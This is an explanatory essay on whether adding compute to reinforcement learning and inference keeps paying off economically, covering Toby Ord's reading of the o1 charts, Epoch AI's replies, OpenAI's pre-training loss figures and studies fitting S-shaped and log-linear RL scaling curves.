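# Whether reinforcement learning and inference-time compute yield economically unbounded returns to compute

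## What the claim says and how returns to compute are measured

Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run an artificial intelligence (AI) model, measured in arithmetic operations, hours of chip time or dollars. Returns to compute are the gains a developer gets from adding more of it. Since 2024 developers have put more and more compute into reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model practises on tasks and a checker scores the results, and into inference, which means running the finished model. Some people in the industry believe that adding compute to either will always pay for itself. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has called added compute "the literal key to increasing revenue", as The Decoder's *OpenAI says it could have grown even faster* reported. The belief combines claims about engineering with a claim about economics, and people often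 take evidence for one as evidence for the other.

### Where the compute goes

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts. In pre-training, the first stage, the model is given a stretch of text and predicts the next token, a unit of about three quarters of an English word. The training program then changes the weights slightly to make the correct token a little more likely. Repeating this over enough text produces a base model, which has wide knowledge and answers quickly and intuitively.

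Reinforcement learning (RL) comes after pre-training. The model attempts a task, such as a programming exercise. A verifier, which is anything that can check an answer, such as a suite of software tests, scores the attempt, and the training program adjusts the weights to favour attempts that scored well. The method therefore depends on having answers that can be checked. Sholto Douglas, who works on RL at the AI company Anthropic, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2025, in *How Does Claude 4 Think?*, that RL in language models had finally worked "given the right feedback loop", though he thought the proof conclusive only for competitive programming and mathematics. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, estimates that when a long task is graded only as a pass or fail, the model gets less than one bit of information per million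 tokens it writes. That is roughly a millionth of what the same computation could yield in pre-training.

Inference is running a model once its weights are fixed. A current model usually writes out a chain of thought before it gives an answer, and a longer chain takes more compute. Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University, told 80,000 Hours that pre-training is like sending someone through school and university, and inference is like giving them 100 or 1,000 minutes to write a report instead of ten.

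A developer pays for training once, but pays for inference every time somebody uses the model. Ord estimates that getting the benefit of a tenfold increase in pre-training from inference instead makes each use about ten times as expensive. In his example, inference has to supply the gains of two model generations, each worth a hundredfold increase in compute. A system that might have cost a dollar an hour to run would then cost $10,000 an hour, and very few employers would pay that.

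A developer can run any number of copies of a model from one set of weights. Training the model may take tens of thousands of chips, while each running copy needs only a few dozen, according to *Train once, deploy many*, an essay from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. A copy that works over many steps with tools is called an agent, and many agents exchanging messages about one problem are called a swarm.

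### The four premises

Stated in full, the claim needs all of the following:

1. More RL keeps making models more capable.
2. More inference on a task keeps improving the result.
3. More copies keep adding useful work.
4. The value of these gains rises at least as fast as their cost.

In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*, SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, expected reinforcement learning on checkable tasks to eventually produce agents that could fully automate remote office work. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”* traces the interest in inference-time compute to o1, a model OpenAI released in 2024 that was trained to reason for thousands of tokens before answering. The same article describes agent swarms as another way to turn compute into performance, "at least up to a point".

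Experiments can test those engineering premises, but the premise about value is harder to test because it concerns what buyers will pay for work that no machine has yet done. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar (2026), describes a cycle in which compute produces better models, better models attract more users, and revenue from those users buys more compute. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, expects demand to exceed all the compute in the world, according to Big Technology's *Greg Brockman On OpenAI’s Plan To Win*.

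Patel gives the economic argument in more detail in *Why compute might get 10x more expensive in coming years*. Suppose a model could do a human software engineer's job while running on the equivalent of one H100, a widely used AI chip. At present wages, that chip should rent for over $250,000 a year, about 15 times its market price. Patel is not sure that ten million such engineers would drive down the value of each, because economists generally believe that skilled immigration does not lower wages in the long run. He allows that a shock this large and fast might be an exception. A reader replied that software is a special case. AI can shorten the design of a drug, but the drug must still be tested in people, and more chips do not make that faster.

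Measuring returns also requires choosing what to count as output. Tokens are easy to count, but people want them only for what they help accomplish. OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026) instead proposes measuring the cost of a successful outcome, including retries, errors and the time people spend on oversight. This is a stricter measure than most capability charts use, and a fair one for a claim about money.

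### What "unbounded" can mean

Returns to compute are economically unbounded if, at every scale, spending another dollar on compute earns more than a dollar. People who call returns unbounded can also mean that performance never levels off, so that a model given more compute always does at least somewhat better, or that output grows without limit. The economic claim does not follow from these other two.

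Output can grow without limit even when spending more on compute is no longer worthwhile. Suppose a firm spends C dollars on compute and gets work worth 20 × √C dollars, with the quality of the work rising slowly as spending increases. It gets $200 of work for $100, $400 for $400, and $2,000 for $10,000. A large enough budget can reach any amount of output. But the firm should stop at $100, because the next dollar brings in 10/√C dollars, which is exactly one dollar at that point and less beyond it. Past $400, the firm loses money overall, although its output is still rising.

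Economic returns can also keep growing after performance stops improving. A model that processes invoices without error cannot get any better at that task, but a second copy can serve a second customer and earn as much as the first. A plateau in performance therefore does not by itself refute the economic claim, as long as there are more customers to serve.

A weaker, practical reading of the claim is that returns hit no ceiling within the budgets developers can reach in the next few years. Almost nobody who builds data centres needs the literal claim, that returns hold at every scale. Patel estimates that AI companies' compute grows about threefold a year. Four more years at that pace would multiply it by 81, slightly less than two tenfold increases, and a developer who expects those two increases to be profitable has a reason to build even if a third would not be. In *The Scaling Series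 Discussion Thread* (2026), Ord wrote that steady gains have come from exponentially increasing inputs, which cannot go on forever. That counts against the literal claim. He also expects gains from RL and inference scaling to start to slow soon, which would count against the practical one, and the dispute over that reading depends on measurements.

### The shapes returns can take

In a 2026 essay on agent swarms for the blog Noahpinion, the futurist Ramez Naam ranks the possibilities from easiest to hardest scaling. The middle of the ranking consists of power laws, in which output grows as the input raised to some exponent below 1. Doubling output then takes 2^(1/exponent) times the input, so small differences in the exponent can greatly change the input required.

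| Shape | What more input does | Input needed to double output |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Output rises in proportion | 2 times |
| Power law, exponent 0.5 | Output rises as the square root | 4 times |
| Power law, exponent 0.2 | Output rises slowly | 32 times |
| Power law, exponent 0.1 | Output rises very slowly | 1,024 times |
| Log-linear | Each tenfold increase adds the same fixed gain | More each time: for instance 10, then 100, then 10,000 times |
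| Levelling off | Gains shrink towards a ceiling | No amount, once double would exceed the ceiling |

Ord told 80,000 Hours that halving a model's remaining prediction error in pre-training takes about a million times the compute, which implies a power-law exponent of roughly 0.05. Naam cites OpenAI's own figures, in which tokens used per researcher rose 124-fold while experiments per researcher rose 1.6-fold. Assuming a power law, the exponent is about 0.1, although much of the token use surely went to things other than running experiments.

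Returns can also be better than linear, and the best argument that AI has such returns comes from Epoch AI. It assumes that, for a given model, doubling inference compute (I) doubles the number of copies running and therefore the output. It also assumes that a developer can replace a tenfold increase in training compute (T) with a 10^c-fold increase in inference compute and get the same output. Output is then proportional to I × T^c. Epoch's earlier work suggests that c is around 1, with a lot of uncertainty. Doubling both kinds of compute multiplies output by 2^(1+c), or four if c is 1, because there are twice as many copies and each produces more with the same compute.

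Epoch acknowledges several limits. The calculation holds prices constant. Developers can usually make the swap only across a few orders of magnitude, and for any given job, more training probably stops being useful beyond some level. Producing a token also takes at least about one operation, so the argument supports increasing returns only for a limited number of doublings. It also assumes that each extra copy adds a full copy's worth of work and that the price of that work stays the same, which is much of what a sceptic about the claim would dispute.

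### Straight lines on logarithmic axes

Log-linear returns are easy to misread because people plot them with compute on a logarithmic axis, where each centimetre multiplies compute by the same factor instead of adding the same amount. For example, if a model scores 20% on a test with $1 of compute, 40% with $10, 60% with $100 and 80% with $1,000, the successive gains of 20 points cost an extra $9, $90 and $900. The four points still form a straight line on the plot, which makes progress look steady.

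OpenAI's launch charts for o1 plotted performance against compute on a logarithmic horizontal axis. Ord's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (Forethought, 2025) contrasts them with the familiar chart of Moore's law, which has the logarithm on the vertical axis. A straight line on the Moore's law chart makes exponential progress look modest, whereas on the o1 charts it makes exponential growth in compute look modest. Ord adds that a test capped at 100% must eventually bend the line into an S-curve, so flattening near the top may reflect only the test's maximum score.

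The whole curve also moves. In January 2025 Ord estimated that better algorithms and cheaper chips together cut the cost of a given result by about a factor of four a year. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) uses this point to argue against his more pessimistic conclusions. Better software around a model can have a similar effect. OpenAI says that retaining earlier reasoning and managing context better raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public tasks of ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, with a sixth of the output tokens and no change to the model. For Ord, the importance of such gains would depend on how they move the curve. Making every result cheaper by a constant factor shifts it to the left, which he rates well below making it steeper or raising the level at which it flattens.

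### The next dollar and the average dollar

The marginal return is what the next unit of compute adds. The average return is the total gain divided by total spending, and it can stay high long after the marginal return has become poor. If every 20 points on the earlier imagined test are worth $200 to a buyer, $100 of compute yields $600 of value, or six dollars for each dollar spent. Raising spending to $1,000 adds $200 of value for another $900, or 22 cents per additional dollar. The sensible stopping point is about $87, where the average return is close to seven dollars per dollar spent.

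Under a power law, the marginal return is exactly the average return times the exponent. With an exponent of 0.1, a developer who has earned an average of $5 per dollar spent will earn 50 cents on the next dollar.

Cheaper compute improves the result a buyer gets for the same money, but it does not raise the amount worth spending on a given task. If the price of compute falls by a factor of four, the buyer in the example gains 12 points, worth $120, at the same spending. The stopping point remains $87 because the slope of a log-linear curve at a given budget does not change. Total spending may still rise, since cheaper compute can bring in work that nobody would have paid for at the old price. The stopping point can change if the value of the task changes. For spending to pay at every scale on a log-linear curve, each step of 20 points has to be worth about ten times as much as the one before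 it, which is the premise about value expressed in numbers.

Company accounts mostly report averages. Friar compares OpenAI's compute, measured by the electrical power of its data centres, with its annualised revenue: 0.2 gigawatts and $2 billion in 2023, 0.6 gigawatts and $6 billion in 2024, and about 1.9 gigawatts and over $20 billion in 2025. The ratio stays near $10 billion per gigawatt, and the compute added in 2025 seems to have brought in nearly $11 billion per gigawatt. These figures don't isolate the marginal return to compute, because OpenAI also released better models and won new customers in those years, and by Friar's own account revenue funds compute as well as resulting from it. Measuring the marginal return would require comparing OpenAI in 2025 with the same company, with the same models and one more gigawatt. Friar firmly believes that the extra capacity would have sped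 up growth, and the figures are consistent with that but don't establish it.

The marginal cost of compute can also differ from its average cost. Patel guesses that Anthropic keeps more than 80% of what it charges for running its Fable model, but says this may not hold for the marginal compute. Google reportedly rents chips from SpaceX at roughly twice the spot price, and a company in that position can pay much more for its newest chips than it pays on average.

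## How much capability further reinforcement learning buys

In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025), Ord accepts that RL has made models much better. He argues that the gains seemed cheap only because RL started from such a small base of compute, and that further gains would soon become expensive because RL scales badly. If he is right, more RL will keep improving models, but developers will not be able to afford much more of it.

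### Reading a slope off the o1 charts

OpenAI's two launch charts for o1 show the model's score on AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students. The left chart plots the score against the compute OpenAI used for RL, and the right against the compute the trained model used to answer. OpenAI left the numbers off both horizontal axes, but Ord could see that each spanned almost exactly a factor of 100.

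Each set of points lies close to a straight line, and the RL line is about half as steep. A hundredfold increase in inference took the score from roughly 20% to 80%, while a hundredfold increase in RL took it from about 33% to 66%. Because the compute axis is logarithmic, half the slope means that RL needs twice as many tenfold increases for the same gain. Inference went from 20% to 80% in two tenfold increases, so RL would need four, or a 10,000-fold increase in compute. A tenfold increase in RL raises the score about as much as a threefold increase in inference (three is roughly the square root of ten).

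Scores near the top or bottom of a test are harder to move than scores in the middle, which could distort the comparison. The usual correction converts scores to log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. By that measure, the RL line gains 1.37 and the inference line gains 2.77, so the inference gain is still about twice as large.

Ord has better support for the inference slope than for the RL slope. With more inference, scores rose at almost the same rate for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 on another AIME test and for several OpenAI models on ARC-AGI-1, an early set of visual puzzles. He notes that some models level off below 80% or improve more slowly. For RL, his main check is a chart from the launch video for o3, the model that followed o1. It covers three tenfold increases in training compute for o1 and one more for o3, on a different version of AIME. Over those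 four increases, the score rose from about 26% to 88%, or 15 to 16 points each, close to the rate in the first chart.

Ord's other checks compare finished models. OpenAI trained o3 with about ten times as much RL as o1, so o1 should need about three times as many tokens to match o3, and OpenAI's comparison fits that. o3 also needs about three times as many tokens to match GPT-5 on SWE-bench, a set of software repairs, and GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. This would fit the same pattern if GPT-5 had ten times the RL of o3. But Ord infers that tenfold increase from the pattern he is testing and has no separate figure for GPT-5's RL compute. A smaller increase with a steeper slope would produce the same result, so the GPT-5 comparison adds little evidence for the pattern.

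Ord then estimates how much more RL compute would match the gain from one GPT generation to the next. From GPT-1 to GPT-4, each generation used about 100 times as much pre-training compute as the last. He cites a 2021 estimate by Jones and another by Epoch AI that inference compute has to grow about 1,000-fold to give the same gain. Because RL needs twice as many tenfold increases as inference, RL compute would have to grow about 1,000,000-fold.

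Ord calls this estimate an educated guess, and it is very sensitive to the middle figure. If inference could replace pre-training one for one, as in the central case of Epoch's argument for increasing returns, the estimate would fall from 1,000,000 to 10,000.

### Why the early gains were cheap

A shallow slope matters little while RL is a tiny part of the training cost. Ord illustrates the step from o1 to o3 with a pre-training cost of 1 unit and an initial RL cost of 0.01. Multiplying RL by ten raises the total from 1.01 to 1.1, or 9%. The same tenfold increase is much more expensive once RL costs as much as pre-training.

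| RL compute, with pre-training as 1 | Total training compute | Total multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 to 0.1 | 1.01 to 1.1 | 1.09 |
| 0.1 to 1 | 1.1 to 2 | 1.8 |
| 1 to 10 | 2 to 11 | 5.5 |
| 10 to 100 | 11 to 101 | 9.2 |

On the o1 slope, each row adds about 15 points, so the four rows together take a model from 20% to 80%. The first two rows roughly double the cost of training, and the last two multiply it by about 50.

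xAI may have been the first company to spend as much compute on RL as on pre-training, as a chart shown at the launch of its Grok 4 model in July 2025 suggested. It trained the model on 200,000 chips in its Colossus data centre. Ord calculates that to gain the equivalent of a GPT generation from RL, xAI would have to replace every one of those chips with five new data centres the size of Colossus, then use five years of the world's electricity production. That calculation multiplies total compute by a million. Increasing only RL a millionfold would multiply the total by about 500,000, because pre-training stays the same size, but nobody could afford that either.

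Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably not far behind xAI. He estimated that developers had by then increased RL about a millionfold while at most doubling the cost of training. He expected that another tenfold increase might bring one more jump in reasoning beyond GPT-5, but that scaling RL would no longer be cheap after that.

Whether a developer should scale RL further also depends on how much people use the model. On Ord's figures, multiplying RL by ten gives the same improvement as letting the model write three times as many tokens. The first adds nine times the existing RL bill and the second adds twice the existing inference bill, so RL is cheaper whenever the inference bill over the model's life is more than 4.5 times the RL bill. When RL costs 1% of pre-training, almost any widely used model meets that condition. At Grok 4's position, where RL costs as much as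 pre-training, the developer would have to expect to spend more than 4.5 times the cost of pre-training on running the model for another tenfold increase in RL to be cheaper, and more than 45 times for the increase after that.

Leading developers already spend more on running their models than on training them, according to Ord, so the third row of the table could make sense for a popular model. Each further step requires ten times as much usage. Even with enough usage, the calculation shows only that RL is cheaper than longer answers, and customers may not value the improvement enough to pay for either.

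### One signal after thousands of tokens

Ord links the poor scaling of reinforcement learning (RL) to how little a model learns from a single pass-or-fail result after generating thousands of tokens. He estimates that RL provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per unit of compute as pre-training does.

A pass-or-fail result carries at most one bit of information, and only when the model passes about half the time. If the model passes a task once in a hundred attempts, the average result carries about 0.08 bits, because almost every result is a predictable failure. A task the model nearly always passes is equally uninformative. Developers therefore have to keep finding tasks of the right difficulty as the model improves, and the supply of good tasks may limit RL as much as the supply of chips does.

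But a low yield of information can explain a shallow slope only if the yield keeps falling as training goes on. If RL always gave a model a ten-thousandth as much information as pre-training for the same compute, its curve would be just as steep, but four orders of magnitude further right on a logarithmic compute axis.

Longer attempts could cause such a fall. Suppose the average attempt lengthens in proportion to the number of training steps. Total compute then grows as the square of the number of steps, so a hundredfold increase in compute allows only ten times as many steps. If capability rises with the logarithm of the number of steps, its slope against the logarithm of compute is half what it would be if attempts stayed the same length. If longer attempts are the cause, developers could make the slope steeper by keeping attempts short or by giving the model credit for partial progress.

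### Epoch AI's reply

In February 2026 Epoch AI gave Ord a similar response. It found the comparison between the o1 charts interesting but thought it provided too little evidence for strong conclusions. The axes have no numbers, each line has only a few points, and scaling trends often depend on details that outsiders cannot see.

Epoch also argued that the slope had probably improved since o3. It cited experiments in which a newer RL method improved more than twice as fast per tenfold increase in compute as GRPO, a widely used method. These experiments show that the choice of method can change the slope a great deal, but they used far less compute than OpenAI used for o1 or o3, so they don't establish what slope leading developers now get. OpenAI had little reason to economise on RL while it was a small part of the total cost, and Epoch thinks developers have probably since found better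 methods and, above all, better and more varied tasks. Developers have also put much of their effort into applying RL to fields other than mathematics and programming, and progress there would not appear in a chart of mathematics scores.

If the slope were doubled, each of Ord's multiples would shrink to its square root. RL would then need 100 times the compute, instead of 10,000 times, to match a hundredfold increase in inference. A gain the size of a GPT generation would take 1,000 times as much RL compute instead of 1,000,000 times. Starting from Grok 4, that would multiply total training compute by about 500.

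This is far below 500,000, but still an inefficient use of compute. A developer could get the same gain by multiplying pre-training compute by 100, which would raise Grok 4's total training compute only about 50-fold. RL would match that only if inference compute could also replace pre-training compute one for one. Epoch's reply therefore undermines Ord's numbers much more than his view that RL is an inefficient substitute for pre-training.

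Epoch agreed with Ord that when a model can already solve a task with more inference, adding inference often seems more efficient than further RL. But RL also enables models to do tasks that they previously could not do with any amount of inference. Epoch cites as examples many of the tasks used by METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. Ord's exchange rate does not apply to those tasks, because the old model would still fail at them with a hundred times more inference.

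This seems the strongest reason to keep spending on RL, although nobody has measured how many more valuable tasks each further tenfold increase in RL compute would make possible. Epoch accepts that RL lets models do harder tasks largely by teaching them to use longer outputs well. Customers therefore still have to pay for the extra inference, though the price of any given result falls quickly.

### Progress since the forecast

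Developers rarely disclose how much compute they spend on RL, so outsiders cannot directly check whether cheap scaling ended when Ord expected. But they can look for a resulting slowdown in measures of capability such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into a single score.

METR has used the index to investigate how much Anthropic's own models speed up the company's research. It found that Anthropic had progressed about twice as fast on the index since October 2025 as before, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). More broadly, METR estimates that capabilities are advancing roughly twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times.

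The doubling depends partly on models that Anthropic has not released. Mowshowitz concedes that one could argue from the public models alone that there was a single jump, with the model called Mythos, and no lasting change of pace. He thinks the internal models rule this out. Either way, progress did not slow in the year after Ord's essay.

The index is a rough measure for this purpose. *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, an Effective Altruism Forum post about the vertical axes of such charts, compares it to IQ. Going from 115 to 130 is not really the same increase in intelligence as going from 85 to 100, and the size of a gain on the index likewise depends on modelling assumptions. A doubled rate on the index need not mean that progress doubled. Still, it would be odd for a serious slowdown to look like an acceleration.

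The index also measures whole models, regardless of what improved them. METR thinks most of the acceleration probably comes from AI systems taking part in AI research, which is different from a good return on RL compute. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes the company's latest flagship to years of combined work on pre-training, RL and alignment, so the model's record scores don't show how much RL contributed. Ord could have been right about RL while progress continued for other reasons.

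### OpenAI's pre-training figures

Better evidence on those other reasons came in November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published *Perplexity and Intelligence*. The paper reports how well the company's base models, going back to GPT-3.5, predict text. Because the measure describes base models, it comes close to separating pre-training from everything developers do afterwards.

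The measure is log-perplexity, also called pre-training loss. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, averaged over all the tokens in a text (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). Lower scores are better, and a model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would score 0.69.

OpenAI tested its models on parts of its own codebase that it had kept out of training. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, which corresponds to a typical probability of 37% for the correct token. GPT-4 scored about 0.91 (40%), and a later model, which Pachocki credits with groundbreaking results in mathematics, scored about 0.76 (47%).

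Most of the improvement after GPT-4 came late. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the losses of 13 OpenAI models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Mowshowitz finds little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, but large gains from GPT-5.3 onwards.

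The flat years fit Ord's account of how RL took over, but they do not prove that pre-training had stopped working, because OpenAI was not trying very hard to scale it. GPT-5 used less pre-training compute than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch estimates reported in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* (2025). Continuing the old trend would have occupied around half of OpenAI's chips for three months, and its researchers had found ways to improve performance with less compute. GPT-4.5, the larger model, stands out in OpenAI's series. Mowshowitz reads its score as close to that of GPT-5.5, which came out well over a year later. Some of the apparent acceleration in 2026 may therefore reflect OpenAI's decision to build bigger base models again.

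### What RL can take credit for

OpenAI's products improved greatly between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. If its base models barely changed, most of that improvement must have come from what OpenAI did after pre-training, which is how Mowshowitz reads the figures. This is good evidence that RL and related methods were worth spending money on in those years.

However, these figures combine the gains from RL with the gains from longer answers. OpenAI points out that a chain of thought makes a model far more capable without lowering its loss. In an earlier analysis of the first reasoning models, Ord found that RL gave a notable boost even when answers stayed the same length. The larger gain came from chains of thought about 30 times as long, which the base model could not have used well. That gain is partly due to RL, which made the longer chains useful, but customers pay for the extra length with every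 answer.

After early 2026, RL's contribution is even harder to separate from that of pre-training, because the base models were also improving quickly. Pachocki regards pre-training as the source of a model's abilities and RL as one way of drawing them out. On that view, the value of RL depends on the base model, so a slope measured on o1 might not hold for a model built on a much better base. His main example is that the mathematical breakthroughs began when OpenAI moved to the model with a loss of about 0.76. Mowshowitz objects that many things were improving at the same time, so the timing alone does not establish that lower loss caused the breakthroughs.

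To measure what RL adds, a developer would have to train one base model with several amounts of RL and compare the results at a fixed answer length. OpenAI's loss series contains no such comparison. Outside researchers have run smaller RL experiments, and some have fitted curves with a ceiling to their results.

If the loss figures are sound, they count against a broader conclusion in Ord's essay. He wrote that pre-training had stalled and that, with RL near its limit, developers might have lost the ability to turn more compute into more intelligence. Yet within about four months, OpenAI's base models were improving faster than at any time since GPT-4. Pachocki attributes the faster improvement mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to automation.

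He doesn't say how much of the drop in loss was due to compute. A better algorithm could have lowered the loss without any extra compute, and so could a larger share of code in the training data, because OpenAI tests its models on code. Raschka would still like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis. Without it, nobody outside OpenAI can work out how much a tenfold increase in pre-training now improves a model.

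According to Mowshowitz, Ord worries that the shape of the graph is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz considers this possible but unlikely, and notes that OpenAI admits it has only a small amount of held-out data. Microsoft has since tested one of its base models on the same data and reported a loss of 0.819, about the same as the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Since a second company can evidently reach the lower range, a quirk of OpenAI's training is a less likely explanation for it.

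Mowshowitz also worries that the scores may not be adjusted for a change in how OpenAI splits text into tokens. OpenAI adopted a new system with a larger vocabulary between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. When each token covers more text, it is harder to predict, so a model can get a worse score per token even if it predicts the text just as well. If the new system used 5% fewer tokens for the same code, a model exactly as good as GPT-4 would score about 0.96 instead of 0.91. Correcting for this would not remove the 2026 drop, but it would make the years before it look less flat. If the correction is needed, OpenAI's base models were improving all along, and RL deserves less of the credit for progress in those years.

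## Whether reinforcement learning reaches a ceiling

Ord's straight line implies that more RL keeps helping but becomes very expensive. If the line bends towards a ceiling, more RL eventually adds almost nothing, however much is spent. The first large systematic study of RL on language models found a bend.

### An S-shaped curve

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on RL runs (a GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour). Most of the runs trained a model with 8 billion weights on mathematics problems with checkable answers. Every 100 training steps, the team tested the model on 1,000 problems it had not trained on, with 16 attempts at each, and recorded the pass rate, the share of attempts that were correct. The pass rate R after an amount C of RL compute followed an S-shaped curve:

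R(C) = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (Cmid/C)^B)

R0 is the pass rate before RL, and A is the ceiling the curve approaches. Cmid is the amount of compute at which the model has made half the gain from R0 to A. B sets how steeply the curve climbs.

The longest run used 100,000 GPU-hours. Its fitted values were a ceiling of 64.5%, a B of 1.70 and a Cmid of about 10,900 GPU-hours. After 10,000 GPU-hours, Cmid/C is 1.09, and 1.09 to the power 1.70 is 1.16, so the model has made 1/(1 + 1.16), or 46%, of the possible gain. The table assumes a starting pass rate of 25%, chosen only for illustration.

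| RL compute (GPU-hours) | Share of the possible gain | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 21% | 33% |
| 10,000 | 46% | 43% |
| 20,000 | 74% | 54% |
| 40,000 | 90% | 61% |
| 80,000 | 97% | 63% |
| 160,000 | 99% | 64% |

Up to 20,000 GPU-hours, each doubling adds 10 or 11 points, and the curve is hard to tell from a straight line. The first doubling in the table takes 5,000 GPU-hours and adds ten points, while the last takes 80,000 and adds about one. Well past Cmid, each doubling divides the remaining distance to the ceiling by a little over three.

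Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of this run, and the second 50,000 followed the forecast closely. But the run had already made about 93% of its possible gain at the 50,000-hour mark, so the forecast covered only the last few points. A similar test on a larger model began at about 90%. These tests are good evidence that the runs leveled off, but weaker evidence that anyone could have forecast the ceiling from the early part of the climb.

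The predicted ceiling also depends heavily on the choice of curve. When the team fitted a power law with a ceiling to the same run, starting at 1,500 GPU-hours, it predicted an eventual pass rate of 100%. Starting the fit at 5,000 GPU-hours lowered the prediction to 74%. The S-shaped curve gave 64.5% from both starting points.

These runs are small by the standards of leading developers. xAI trained Grok 4 on 200,000 chips, which would provide 100,000 GPU-hours in half an hour.

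### What moves the ceiling

The S-shaped law describes one model, trained on one set of problems by one method. Changing any of these can change the ceiling, and Khatri and colleagues measured several such changes.

| Change to the run | Ceiling before | Ceiling after |
|---|---|---|
| More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer | 52% | 61% |
| Attempts of up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | 61% | 64.5% |
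| 2,048 attempts per training step instead of 768 | 61% | 64.5% |
| A much larger model, Llama 4 Scout | 61% | 71% |

Repeat runs suggest an error of about two points either way. The larger model also learned faster, overtaking the 8-billion-weight model with a sixth of its RL compute. Changing the loss function, the formula that turns the scores of attempts into changes to the weights, also raised the ceiling.

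Other choices mostly changed how quickly a run approached its ceiling. They included how the team averaged results across attempts, how it rescaled rewards, and whether it penalised long answers. The paper is inconsistent about the method for generating new attempts while training continues on earlier ones. The main text gives two such methods similar ceilings, but an appendix describes the choice of method as one of the few that shift the ceiling.

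After combining the best options into one recipe, the team undid them one at a time, in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. The ceilings now differed by at most about two points. Even removing the more precise arithmetic, which had added nine points to an early version, made little difference on the 8-billion-weight model. The early version's low ceiling therefore probably came from a fault in the training method that more than one of the later changes could correct. A developer whose run levels off can't conclude from the plateau alone that RL has reached its limit.

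Better arithmetic raises the ceiling at very little cost to the developer. A larger model or a longer chain of thought also raises it, but makes every answer more expensive.

### A straight line fits as well

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, compared the S-shaped law with a log-linear one, which has no ceiling:

R(C) = R0 + b × log(C/Cref)

Here b sets how much the score rises each time compute is multiplied by a given factor, and Cref is the compute at which the line begins to rise from the starting score. Meta reported this pattern for its Muse Spark model, whose training scores rose log-linearly with RL steps.

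The team trained Qwen3-14B-Base, an open model with 14 billion weights, in two separate runs. One used 48,000 mathematics problems, and the other added 5,000 programming problems. They fitted both laws to the first 200 training steps, then continued training to step 350, by which point each run had used nearly twice as much compute as at step 200.

The two laws were almost indistinguishable over the first 200 steps. The team reports an R² above 0.99 on average for both (R² is the share of the variation in scores that a curve accounts for, so 1 is a perfect fit). That figure presumably describes the fit to scores averaged over five tests, because the R² values for single tests range from about 0.85 to 0.99.

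In the later steps, the mathematics run stayed closer to the straight line. The run with added programming problems began to level off on most of the tests, so the line predicted scores that were too high. Forecasts for mathematics and for the average score remained good up to about twice the compute used for the fit, but forecasts for programming and planning tests were much less reliable.

The two laws look so similar because the slope of an S-shaped curve changes little near its midpoint. If q is the share of the possible gain made so far, the slope against the logarithm of compute is proportional to q × (1 − q). That product is 0.25 at the halfway point and 0.21 at both 30% and 70%. Between 30% and 70% of the gain, the slope therefore varies by only about a sixth, which noise in test scores can easily hide.

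The difference becomes large once a developer extrapolates. In the earlier example, a straight line through the points at 5,000 and 20,000 GPU-hours predicts a pass rate of 85% at 160,000 GPU-hours, while the S-shaped curve predicts 64%.

A ceiling estimated before the bend can also depend on how the researcher measures compute. For the programming run, Cheng and colleagues fitted a ceiling of 48.5% on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, when they measured compute in GPU-hours, but 38% when they fitted the same scores against training steps. In the mathematics run, the fitted ceiling on one test was 100%, the highest value the procedure allowed. Cheng and colleagues caution against reading any of these values as a long-run limit.

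Researchers therefore cannot tell from present fits whether the ceiling is distant or absent. Where a run has clearly flattened, as in the longest run by Khatri and colleagues, there is good evidence of a ceiling for that model, method and set of problems. Where scores are still climbing, laws with and without a ceiling both fit, and researchers have tested their forecasts only up to about double the compute, or slightly more. The tenfold increase in RL compute that developers are considering is well outside that range.

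### How pre-training changes the return

If the base model partly determines the ceiling, a developer can raise the ceiling by spending more on pre-training. Testing this on large language models would mean training many base models and running RL on each, which is too expensive for most researchers. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) used chess instead. They pre-trained small language models on records of human games, showed them examples of possible lines of play, and then ran RL on chess puzzles. A model earned a reward only if it found every move of the solution.

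From 36 combinations of pre-training and RL, they fitted a joint law:

score = f(L) + g(N, T) × log10(C/Cref)

L is the pre-training loss, N is the number of weights, T is the number of pre-training tokens and C is RL compute. The first term is the score a model reaches with a fixed reference amount of RL, and it rises as the loss falls. The second term contains the gain from each further tenfold increase in RL, which grows with the amount of pre-training data and, more weakly, with model size. So a better base model scores higher with the same RL and improves faster as RL increases.

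The team used a log-linear term for RL because most of the runs ended before the curve could level off. That term has no ceiling, so the law can't show whether RL has one. Only the runs with 20-million-weight models went far enough to level off. Their fitted ceilings ranged from 12% to 47% and were higher for models with better pre-training.

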